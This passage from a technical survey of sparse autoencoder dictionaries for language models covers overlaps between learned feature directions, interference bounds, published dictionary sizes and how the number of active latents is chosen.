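Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found a similar contrast in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The directions most closely tied to the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts with one-token answers, regardless of the model's width. This number is low partly because the method allows at most 12 dimensions in each of two groups of directions, plus one for the predicted token. The thousands of other directions had little variance and only weak alignment with the next token's output vector, but the models needed them at every step of generating text.

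Small components of the weight matrices can also be essential. In the matrices that produce attention values in Llama 3 8B, Dewage and colleagues removed about a fifth of the components, all small enough to look like random noise. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66% to 25%, which is no better than guessing.

To estimate how many dimensions a model needs across many texts, Wang and colleagues removed all the activation components at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and restored them in order of variance, largest first. Recovering 99% of the lost performance required 96.9% of the dimensions for the residual stream (about 3,970 of 4,096) and 39.1% for attention outputs (about 1,600). These are upper estimates, because a subspace chosen by its effect on predictions might be smaller than one chosen by variance. Still, the result suggests that d for this model's stream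 is close to the full width, even though any single prediction is sensitive to far fewer directions.

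## Cosine similarities among learned dictionary directions

A model can spread its features over nearly the full width of the residual stream and still have many feature directions that overlap heavily. Anyone with a sparse autoencoder's weights can look for such overlaps by comparing the decoder directions of its latents. Most pairs are nearly orthogonal, but a typical latent has much closer neighbors than it would in a random set of directions, and this closeness seems to depend on what the language model has learned.

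### Which overlaps to compare

The cosine similarities between all pairs of directions show how evenly a dictionary covers the space. Each direction's similarity to its nearest neighbor shows whether any other direction is close to it, and its similarity to its 10th or 100th nearest neighbor shows how large the clusters of similar directions are. All of these depend on the number of directions N and the width d, so a fair comparison needs a random set with the same N and d.

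The table gives approximate medians for random sets of directions, each the same size as one of four real dictionaries. Joseph Bloom trained the GPT-2 dictionary. The others come from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B. Like most published histograms, the table ranks neighbors by highest cosine similarity, which ignores negative overlaps.

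| Dictionary | Width d | Directions N | Nearest neighbor | 10th neighbor | 100th neighbor | Largest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 24,576 | 0.145 | 0.121 | 0.095 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.10 |

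An average over all pairs of directions can hide close neighbors. Suppose each of the 16,384 directions in the Gemma row has one near-duplicate, giving 8,192 pairs with an overlap of 0.9, and all other overlaps are random. Because there are 134 million pairs in total, the mean overlap rises only from 0 to 0.00005, and the root-mean-square overlap from 0.0208 to 0.0220.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses Markov's inequality to show that the share of pairs with an absolute overlap of at least τ is at most the mean squared overlap divided by τ². Even if the mean squared overlap were exactly 1/d, as for random directions, this limit would allow each of the 16,384 latents an average of 28 neighbors with an absolute overlap of at least 0.5.

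Chance overlaps can look like real alignment when they are compared with the wrong baseline. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares a dictionary for the effects of fine-tuning with a Gemma Scope dictionary for the original model, in 3,584 dimensions. The best match for each fine-tuning latent had an average cosine similarity of about 0.071 and a median of about 0.066. The paper infers a weak alignment because the average is above zero, but zero is the expected value for a single random pair. The best of 16,384 random overlaps in this many dimensions is typically about 0.066, so if the Gemma Scope dictionary was of that size, the median latent matched no better than chance.

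Nearest-neighbor overlaps are also a poor way to estimate how many features a model has. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measure superposition by the average absolute overlap between each feature and its nearest neighbor. This average is about 0.15 in their artificial benchmark, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They optimized the directions to reduce overlap, but random directions give almost the same value. They estimate that a billion features in a model as wide as Gemma 2 2B would produce a similar average. For random directions at that width, the average would be about 0.09 with 16,384 features and 0.13 with a billion, so 60,000 times as many features would raise it by only about half.

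### Dictionaries for the residual stream

In Bloom's dictionary for the residual stream entering layer 10 of GPT-2 small, nearest neighbors have much higher cosine similarities than in a random set of directions. Similarities between latents and their 10th and 100th nearest neighbors are also higher than in the random set. Pairs of near-duplicates would raise the similarities for nearest neighbors but not for 100th neighbors, so either the latents belong to large groups of related directions or the dictionary as a whole must be concentrated in some dimensions more than others.

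*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found a similar shift in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The paper tested whether many latents crowd along a single curved surface, which would give them extremely close neighbors. Nearest-neighbor cosine similarities were substantially higher than for random directions, but few were close to 1. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

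In the 16,384-latent dictionaries for layers 10 and 20 of the same model, the most similar pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.92 and the most opposite pair −0.99. The largest overlap in a random set of this size would be about 0.12. A dictionary's largest overlap is therefore a poor choice of ε for a packing formula, since a few unusual pairs would determine the result.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) measured cosine similarities within one group of related latents. They started from a latent at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to historical events that harmed humanity, then collected 36 similar latents, 24 from a dictionary of 131,072 and six from each of two dictionaries of 32,768. The topics included wars, pandemics and hurricanes. Even the two least similar latents had a cosine similarity of 0.28, about three times the largest value in the random sets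 they generated for comparison.

This example shows that such groups exist but not how common they are, because He and colleagues chose the starting latent by hand. Pooling three dictionaries for the same activations also brings in several versions of the same latent, such as the four of the 36 that respond to COVID-19.

### Dictionaries for feed-forward layers

Some autoencoders reconstruct the activations of a feed-forward layer's neurons instead of the residual stream. In a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, the cosine similarities between commonly active latents had a variance of 0.002, about four times the 1/2,048 expected for random directions. Their mean was only 0.0026, so a component shared by all latents cannot explain the difference.

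These overlaps don't carry over to the stream. The model's stream has 512 dimensions, so the matrix that maps the neurons back to it discards at least three quarters of the neuron space's dimensions. Two latents with orthogonal directions among the neurons can therefore have the same effect on the stream, and two that overlap heavily can have nearly orthogonal effects.

### Encoder and decoder directions

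As in the earlier two-feature example, a readout can avoid interference from an overlapping neighbor by tilting until it is orthogonal to that neighbor's direction. If the two features' directions have an overlap of c, the readout's cosine similarity with its own feature's direction falls to √(1 − c²), which is 0.8 when c is 0.6. A gap between a latent's encoder and decoder directions may therefore be a sign that training has reduced such interference.

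A feature's encoder and decoder directions commonly differ. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average encoder–decoder cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The Llama Scope averages were well below the Gemma values at every depth. He et al. initialized each Llama Scope encoder as a copy of its decoder, so training moved the two apart.

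In a dictionary for the one-layer model's neurons, the median similarity was 0.5 among the commonly active latents. If interference explains these gaps, latents with close neighbors should have the lowest values. Neighbors are probably not the only cause, because an encoder also has to avoid directions in which the activations vary strongly for unrelated reasons.

Comparing only decoder directions can also miss a flaw in the dictionary. In the one-layer model's dictionary, about 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, although their decoder directions were very different.

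### Leverage and the interference floor

High overlaps between neighbors do not show how much interference would remain with the best possible readouts. Borobia and colleagues calculate this from the decoder directions alone:

1. They rescale all N directions to length 1 and add up the d × d matrices v_j v_jᵀ to get a matrix M. For any readout b, the squared responses to all N features then add up to bᵀMb.
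2. They define the leverage of feature i as h_i = v_iᵀM⁻¹v_i. Among readouts that return exactly 1 for feature i, the one with the least interference is M⁻¹v_i/h_i. Its squared responses to all the other features add up to 1/h_i − 1.
3. The leverages always add up to d, so they average d/N. Total interference is lowest when all the leverages are equal, because a small h_i makes 1/h_i very large. The average squared interference is then (N − d)/(d(N − 1)), the floor set by the Welch bound.
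4. They divide the dictionary's own average by this floor, which gives the ratio

R = d/(N(N − d)) × (1/h₁ + … + 1/h_N − N)

Much like capacity in the toy models, leverage divides d dimensions among N features. A feature with leverage 1 can be read out without interference, while one with leverage near 0 is hard to separate from the others.

For example, three directions in a plane that are 120 degrees apart each have a leverage of 2/3, so the ratio is 1. If two of them instead lie along the horizontal axis and one along the vertical, the leverages are ½, ½ and 1. The vertical feature has no interference, but each horizontal feature has a squared interference of 1 from the other. The average over all six ordered pairs is 1/3 and the floor is 1/4, so the ratio is 4/3.

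Borobia and colleagues applied this to 40 released matrices from five model families. Twenty-four were autoencoder decoders. The other 16 contain the vectors that feed-forward neurons write to the stream in LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines attention with convolution. All 40 had more interference than random directions of the same N and d, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The table shows some of the results.

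| Set of directions | Ratio to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random directions, 7 sets | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SmolLM2-135M with random weights, 10 layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| SmolLM2-135M, lowest layer and deepest layer | 1.0105 and 1.0319 |
| LFM2.5-350M neurons, lowest layer and deepest layer | 1.0083 and 1.0240 |
| Pythia-160M with 4,096, 32,768 and 65,536 latents | 1.0674, 1.0749 and 1.0734 |
| Qwen3-8B residual stream, last layer and layer 17 | 1.0178 and 1.2018 |

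The ratio varied far more with layer than with dictionary size. In the Qwen models, it was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the last layer sampled, but other models did not follow this pattern.

EleutherAI, a research group, trained autoencoders on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights, using the same procedure and data. The random copy's dictionaries stayed close to the floor in all ten layers, so fitting an autoencoder does not by itself produce the excess above it. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned, though they had only one such pair of models. Leverage is also more informative here than the usual automated scores for latents, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that those scores fail to separate trained models from random ones.

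The average excess is modest, since a ratio of 1.2 raises typical interference by about 10%. Narrowing a stream from 4,096 to 3,400 dimensions would have roughly the same effect, and would lower the earlier estimated limit of 37 active features among a million to about 31.

The least readable latents do much worse than the average. Borobia and colleagues also calculated a number of active features at which some combination is guaranteed to make a dot product and a threshold fail for at least one latent. That number was between 13 and 45 for the released matrices, 4 to 40 lower than for matching random sets. The combination that causes the failure may never occur in text.

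The ratio measures only how evenly the unavoidable interference is spread across the features, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that a dictionary is well arranged. For example, if a dictionary consists of k copies of the d coordinate axes, M is k times the identity matrix and every leverage is 1/k, which equals d/N, so the dictionary is exactly at the floor. But each direction has k − 1 exact duplicates, and no decoder can determine which copy is active.

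The directions of latents that never activate affect every other latent's leverage, even though they have no effect on the reconstruction. Two autoencoders that produce the same reconstructions can therefore have different ratios. The widest dictionaries are the most likely to contain inactive latents.

### Related meanings, clusters and opposite pairs

Latents with very similar directions tend to be active on the same text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared the latents of two small GPT-2 dictionaries. Among pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activations were.

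Weaker relationships show up as clusters. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of 16,384 latents at layer 12 were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. They grouped the latents by shared activity, without using their directions, and found that the groups also occupied separate regions of the space. One group was active mostly on code and mathematics, another on short messages and dialogue, and a third on scientific papers.

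The match between activity and direction was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled cluster labels. With so many latents, even a loose relationship would be highly statistically significant, so this result rules out chance but doesn't show that the clusters are tight.

Li and colleagues also found that the decoder directions vary more along some dimensions than others. At layer 12, the variance along the i-th largest component fell roughly as i^−0.47 over the first 100 components, so the first had about nine times the variance of the 100th. In layers 0 and 24, the ratio was only about three. For random directions, the variances are nearly equal. This unevenness has little effect on leverage, because M⁻¹ largely cancels it. It therefore does not explain the excess interference in the decoders that Borobia and colleagues measured.

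Most opposite directions have a different origin. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope dictionaries. Many of these latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. For each pair of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, then scored each latent by its highest product. If the encoder directions and the decoder directions are both nearly opposite, both similarities are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found none among these latents.

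A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to describe a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. One such pair closely tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. These latents seem to reflect the residual stream itself. When Sun and colleagues removed the dimensions they span at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on the rest, it learned very few frequently active latents.

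Opposite directions need not represent opposite meanings. A comparison of 20 hand-picked pairs of Gemma Scope latents with opposite meanings, such as happy and sad, found average similarities close to those of random pairs. The most opposite pairs of directions had automatically generated descriptions that seemed unrelated, such as "sports-related injuries" and celestial bodies. This mismatch is unsurprising if the latents are frequently active, because short descriptions rarely capture what such latents represent.

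### Overlap as a cost and as information

One view treats all overlap as a cost. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study what happens when a researcher changes the strength of one feature by δ. They prove an upper limit on the average squared error that interference causes in the model's output:

error ≤ C(N − 1)μ(kσ² + δ²)

Here μ is the mean squared overlap, k the number of active features, σ² the variance of their strengths and C a constant that depends on how the features affect the output. The limit falls as μ decreases, but by the Welch bound (N − 1)μ is at least N/d − 1. For the dictionary in the experiments, with N = 65,536 latents and width d = 2,304, that minimum is 27.4, compared with 28.4 for random directions. Arranging the directions better can therefore remove the overlap that training adds, but very little of the interference that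 random directions would cause.

The theorem also assumes that the model reads each feature along its own direction and that the correct output contains no interference, so overlap is harmful by definition.

The other view is that overlaps between related features help a model generalize. If a later layer learns to respond to "pandemic", it will also respond somewhat to any feature with a similar direction, including one that was rare in training. Correlated features in the toy models similarly strengthened each other's readings.

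*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) provides evidence for this view from Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. Its 32 directions come from pairs of opposite words, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, not from a learned dictionary. The cosine similarities between these directions closely matched the correlations between people's ratings of 360 words on the same scales. Three components explained more than 45% of the variance across the directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with the 9% they would explain if the directions were orthogonal.

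Steering experiments showed that these overlaps affect the model's behavior. Kozlowski and Boutyline moved the residual stream along one scale's direction at a word's tokens and asked the model to rate the word on another scale. The ratings shifted in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions, so making "piano" more beautiful could also make it softer. This side effect is a nuisance for researchers who want to change only one property, but it may be a reasonable inference if beautiful things tend to be soft.

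#### Training with an orthogonality penalty

If overlap is mainly a cost, a model should do at least as well without it. Miller and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B:

1. They continued training an existing autoencoder on math problems, with a penalty on squared overlaps between decoder directions. Each step applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen latents, because comparing all 65,536 would have been too slow.
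2. They froze the decoder and inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, so that all information had to pass through 20 active latents per token.
3. They fine-tuned the language model's attention layers, along with the autoencoder's remaining weights, to work with the frozen decoder.

Stronger penalties steadily reduced the overlaps. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, did not differ significantly between penalties. Changing a single latent also had fewer side effects. In one case, the researchers replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a problem about writing letters. The model wrote about Aquaman and still gave the correct answer, 624.

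The result shows that a model can adapt to a more orthogonal dictionary on this task. Because fine-tuning changed the model, we cannot conclude that the original model's features were more orthogonal than they had seemed. The result is also a weak test of generalization, since the fine-tuning data included variations on GSM8K's training problems. The benefits of overlap might appear only on less familiar tasks.

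#### Overlap that comes from the autoencoder

Some latents may overlap even when the model's own features don't. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" along orthogonal directions, and both are active whenever a text mentions a dog. An autoencoder can save one active latent by using a single latent for both, with a direction along v_dog + c·v_animal. This is called feature absorption. The combined latent has a cosine similarity of c/√(1 + c²) with the separate "animal" latent, or 0.71 for c = 1.

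*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) uses an orthogonality penalty to discourage absorption and a related problem in which one latent merges independent features. The penalty is meant to improve the dictionary, whereas Miller and colleagues aim to improve the language model.

The overlap between latents also depends on how many can be active at once. In toy data with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that the average absolute overlap is lowest when this number matches the true number of active features. With too many or too few, the autoencoder mixes correlated features, which makes its directions more alike.

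The comparison with a randomly initialized model does not rule out these explanations. A random model has probably not learned a hierarchy of features such as "animal" and "dog", so an autoencoder has much less to absorb. The excess in trained models could come from overlaps between the model's own features, from the way autoencoders combine features that occur together, or from both. Artificial data with known hierarchies and correlations, such as SynthSAEBench, could help separate these causes, because researchers could compare the overlaps between learned latents with the overlaps between the true directions.

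## Dictionary sizes and active counts compared with the bounds

Published dictionaries have up to 34 million latents, and a space of a few thousand dimensions can hold that many nearly orthogonal directions. The number of latents active on each token, however, usually exceeds the limit for simple linear readouts of random directions. Whoever trains the autoencoder largely chooses this number, so a count above the limit does not show that the language model exceeds it.

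### Published dictionaries

The largest dictionaries come from two older proprietary models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes one trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. Neither company disclosed its model's width.

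Later collections cover open models, whose widths are public. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides autoencoders trained on every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for five Gemma 3 models. Two collections from Alibaba followed in 2026, *Qwen-Scope* and the Qwen3-Instruct SAE suite in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues).

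The table lists dictionaries for the residual stream. A latent is dead if it never activates in a large sample of text (10 million tokens for Claude and GPT-4). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Source | Model | Width d | Latents N | N/d | Active per token | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | unknown | 1,048,576 | unknown | under 300 | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | unknown | 4,194,304 | unknown | under 300 | 35% |
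| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | unknown | 33,554,432 | unknown | under 300 | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | unknown | 16 million | unknown | – | 7% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 768 | 131,072 | 171 | several settings | – |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 7 to 455 | several settings | – |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 5 to 293 | several settings | – |
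| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 8 and 32 | about 50 | few |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 26 to 1,638 | 10 to 150 | – |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 3 to 195 | 10 to 150 | – |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 | 50 or 100 | very few |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 16 and 64 | 50 and 100 | very few |
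| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 16 | 50 or 100 | very few |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 16,384 and 65,536 | 8 and 32 | 80 or 160 | – |

Excluding dead latents changes the ranking, because the dictionary with 34 million latents has only about 12 million live ones, fewer than the roughly 15 million in the GPT-4 dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They prevented most of these deaths by starting each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Some latents counted as dead may be rarely active. A latent that is active on an average of one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens.

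The "millions of features" in some announcements are totals over many separate dictionaries. Llama Scope has 21 million latents across 256 dictionaries for different layers and sublayers, but no single dictionary has more than 131,072. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million across over 400 dictionaries. The same feature can appear in the dictionaries of many layers, so these totals are not counts of distinct features.

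### Dictionary size and overlap

The next table compares the dictionaries of known width with both kinds of bound. The overlap column shows the largest absolute overlap that N random directions in d dimensions would typically have. The limit is d/(8 ln N), the typical-case limit given earlier for a dot product with a threshold of ½.

| Model | Width d | Latents N | Largest random overlap | Limit on active features | Published active count |
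|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 1,048,576 | 0.28 | 6 | 10, 50 or 150 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 131,072 | 0.23 | 8 | several settings |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 65,536 | 0.14 | 23 | 80 or 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 0.14 | 22 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.13 | 26 | 107 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 0.15 | 21 | several settings |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | 0.12 | 32 | several settings |
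| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 0.09 | 49 | about 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.10 | 43 | about 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.10 | 46 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 0.09 | 57 | 50 or 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 1,048,576 | 0.10 | 48 | 10, 50 or 150 |

All of these dictionaries could fit in their models' residual streams with little overlap between directions. At the width of Gemma 2 2B, a million random directions have a largest overlap of 0.15, and a billion have a largest overlap of about 0.18. Reaching 0.3 would take roughly 10^24 random directions. The most crowded dictionary, with 1,638 directions per dimension in Gemma 3 270M, needs no overlap above 0.28. A shortage of room therefore cannot explain why real dictionaries contain pairs that overlap by 0.9 or more.

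The same is probably true of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by an outside researcher, considers widths of about 8,200 and 12,000, which are guesses based on other models. The conclusion barely depends on them, because the largest overlap among 34 million random directions would be 0.09 at the smaller width and 0.07 at the larger.

### Active counts and the limit

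Most of the active counts are above the limit. The 50 active latents in Llama Scope are close to it, and the Qwen3.5-27B dictionaries with 50 are below it, but every count of 100 or more is above it. Claude 3 Sonnet would need a width of about 41,600 for 300 of its 34 million features to be active, though the true average number of active features may be well below 300.

A better threshold raises the limit by half or a little more, which covers Llama Scope but not most of the other dictionaries. The dictionaries are even further from a worst-case guarantee. Borobia and colleagues calculate that at the active counts these dictionaries use, almost every feature could be misread under some combination of active features, even if the directions were random. They also prove that no arrangement of more than d + 1 directions guarantees correct readings beyond about d/2 active features, which is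 1,152 for Gemma 2 2B.

#### One dictionary in detail

Neuronpedia's *7-GEMMASCOPE-RES-65K*, a page on a public site for browsing latents, describes a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B. It has 65,536 latents, of which 107 are active on an average token. Suppose that the directions are random, each active latent has strength 1, and each readout lies along its latent's own direction. The typical interference is then

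√(107/2,304) ≈ 0.22

An inactive latent reads above ½ if its interference is more than 2.3 times this typical size, which happens about 1% of the time. With 65,429 inactive latents, this produces about 670 false positives per token, six times the number of active latents.

Raising the threshold removes most of the false positives but misses some active latents.

| Threshold | False positives per token | Missed latents per token |
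|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 670 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34 |

The readouts make the fewest errors at about 0.8, where they detect 88 of the 107 active latents and add 7 false positives. At four times the limit, the readouts are therefore unreliable but still useful.

The autoencoders in Gemma Scope learn a separate threshold for each latent, which helps because some latents are much rarer than others. If false positives and misses are equally costly, the best threshold for a latent that is active with probability p is

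½ + (k/d) ln((1 − p)/p)

For a latent active on 1% of tokens, this gives 0.71. For one active on one token in 100,000, it gives 1.03, which exceeds the latent's own strength, so the readout would miss more than half of its occurrences. Doubling that latent's strength to 2 would reduce the misses to about 0.03%. Because the latent is so rare, the extra strength would add almost nothing to the average interference on other latents. Rare features are therefore readable at this level of crowding if they are strong when they occur.

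#### Unequal strengths

Strong latents are easier to read but make weak ones harder to read. Suppose that 7 of the 107 active latents have strength 5 and the other 100 have strength 1. The squared strengths add up to 275 instead of 107, and the typical interference rises from 0.22 to 0.35. A threshold of ½ now gives about 4,800 false positives. A threshold of 1.5 gives fewer than one and still catches all seven strong latents, but misses more than 90 of the weak ones.

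The total active count is therefore a poor measure of how much the latents in a vector interfere with each other. If most of them are very weak, 107 active latents may interfere no more than 20 strong ones. If a few are very strong, matching pursuit can reduce the interference on the rest back to 0.21.

#### Correlated features and unexplained activity

Related latents overlap systematically. In the group of Llama Scope latents for historical disasters, every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.28. If two of these latents are active at strength 1, together they add at least 0.56 to the reading along any other member's direction, even if that member is inactive. False positives therefore tend to fall on related latents, such as "hurricane" in a text about an earthquake and a flood. The same overlaps help detect the third latent when it is active, and tilted encoder directions can prevent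 some false positives.

The part of the stream that the dictionary fails to reconstruct also interferes with readings. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that two smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 6 of the same model left 23% and 19% of the variance unexplained. If 20% were unexplained at layer 7 and spread evenly over all directions, the interference variance would rise by a quarter, and the false positives at a threshold of ½ from 670 to about 1,200.

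A published active count cannot show how many of these errors occur, because a latent counts as active whenever its encoder output exceeds the threshold. Some of the 107 active latents may be false positives, and checking this requires data with known features.

The SynthSAEBench benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provides such data at a similar level of crowding. An average of 34 of its 16,384 features are active at once in 768 dimensions, over three times the limit of 10, and the typical interference is 0.21 times the features' strength. No autoencoder design they tested recovered the features perfectly. Allowing more active latents detected more of the true occurrences but also produced more false positives. Designs based on matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors well but found the true features poorly, because they used extra latents to fit the interference. Better reconstruction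 is therefore weak evidence that a decoder identifies the right features.

### How the active count is chosen

The main ways to set the active count are:

- **L1 penalty.** Templeton and colleagues added a cost proportional to the latents' total activation. The trainer chooses the size of the cost, and the active count follows from it.
- **TopK.** Gao and colleagues kept the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. *Qwen-Scope* uses this method with k = 50 or 100.
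- **A target average.** McDougall and colleagues penalized the squared difference between the average active count and a chosen target, so training pushes the count up if it is too low and down if it is too high. Individual tokens can have more or fewer active latents than the average.

Counts of active latents for the same model vary widely with researchers' choices, including the training method. For Qwen3-4B, Vompa used 32 active latents, while *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used 192. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues found that switching from an L1 penalty to TopK cut the count from about 150 to 50 with no loss in reconstruction quality. Because the language model was the same, at least one of the two counts must differ from its true number of active features.

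Active counts also depend partly on convention. Gemma Scope offers several counts for each layer, but researchers often use the "canonical" versions, which average close to 100 active features according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). For Gemma Scope 2, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists target ranges of 10 to 20, 30 to 60, and 60 to 150.

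The input text has a smaller effect on active counts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ran two Gemma Scope dictionaries with nominal active counts of 36 and 70 on Wikipedia articles and measured averages of 38.3 and 76.1.

Reconstruction error keeps falling as more latents become active, so it does not show how many are needed to capture all the features the model is using. For a GPT-4 dictionary with 65,536 latents, the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their results gives an unexplained variance of 45% with 32 active latents, 36% with 128 and 30% with 512.

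A larger dictionary can also make up for having fewer active latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction. Such a dictionary would give no information about the model's features.

### Counts that are too low or too high

When the active count is too low, an autoencoder can reduce its error by learning the wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with 50 artificial features in 100 dimensions, of which 11 are active on average. An autoencoder trained with only 5 active latents learned incorrect directions and had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct directions and the same restriction.

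The error is lower because one latent can partly represent several features that occur together, such as "animal" and "dog". When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one might pick up a negative component of the other. For example, a latent for French poetry might pick up a negative "Harry Potter" component.

Setting the count of active latents too high did less damage than setting it too low. With 18 active latents instead of 11, many latents still matched true features, while with 5, every latent was affected. Gradually lowering the count from 20 to 11 led to the correct features, but starting at 2 and raising it left many latents wrong.

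The paper concludes that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents. It estimates the right count from the angles between the decoder directions and the activations, and in Gemma 2 2B this estimate matched the count at which small groups of latents best predicted known properties of text. If the conclusion is right, language models have more active features than published dictionaries suggest, and their active counts are even further above the limit for random directions. However, the main artificial experiments used exactly orthogonal features, so they do not show how interference affects the best count.

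Real models show similar trade-offs. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could predict each of 61 known properties, such as the language of a text. As the active count rose, accuracy first improved and then declined. At 512 active latents, two-thirds of the stream's width, many latents were active on a large share of tokens. Reconstruction becomes trivial as the count approaches d, because d independent directions can reproduce any vector.

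In Qwen3-1.7B, He, Wang and colleagues found that doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance. But when they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were better with 160. The extra latents evidently captured small components that add little to explained variance but matter to later layers.

A fixed count also causes a problem on individual tokens. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that under TopK, rephrasing a sentence can make a latent inactive just because other latents now rank higher, even if the evidence for its feature is as strong as before. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues avoided this by replacing the ranking after training with a fixed threshold that kept the average count the same. Whether a latent is active then depends only on its own value, and the count can vary with the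 text.

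## Whether dictionary entries count the model's features

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, so that number can overcount the model's features, when several latents represent one feature, or undercount them, when some features have no latent. Both errors occur, often in the same dictionary, and nobody has yet corrected for them well enough to estimate N for a language model.

### Splitting and composition

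When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, general latents often split into more specific ones. Bussmann and Leask give an example from GPT-2 small in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. A dictionary with 768 latents has a single latent for weekday names, while one with 49,152 latents for the same model has separate latents for individual days.

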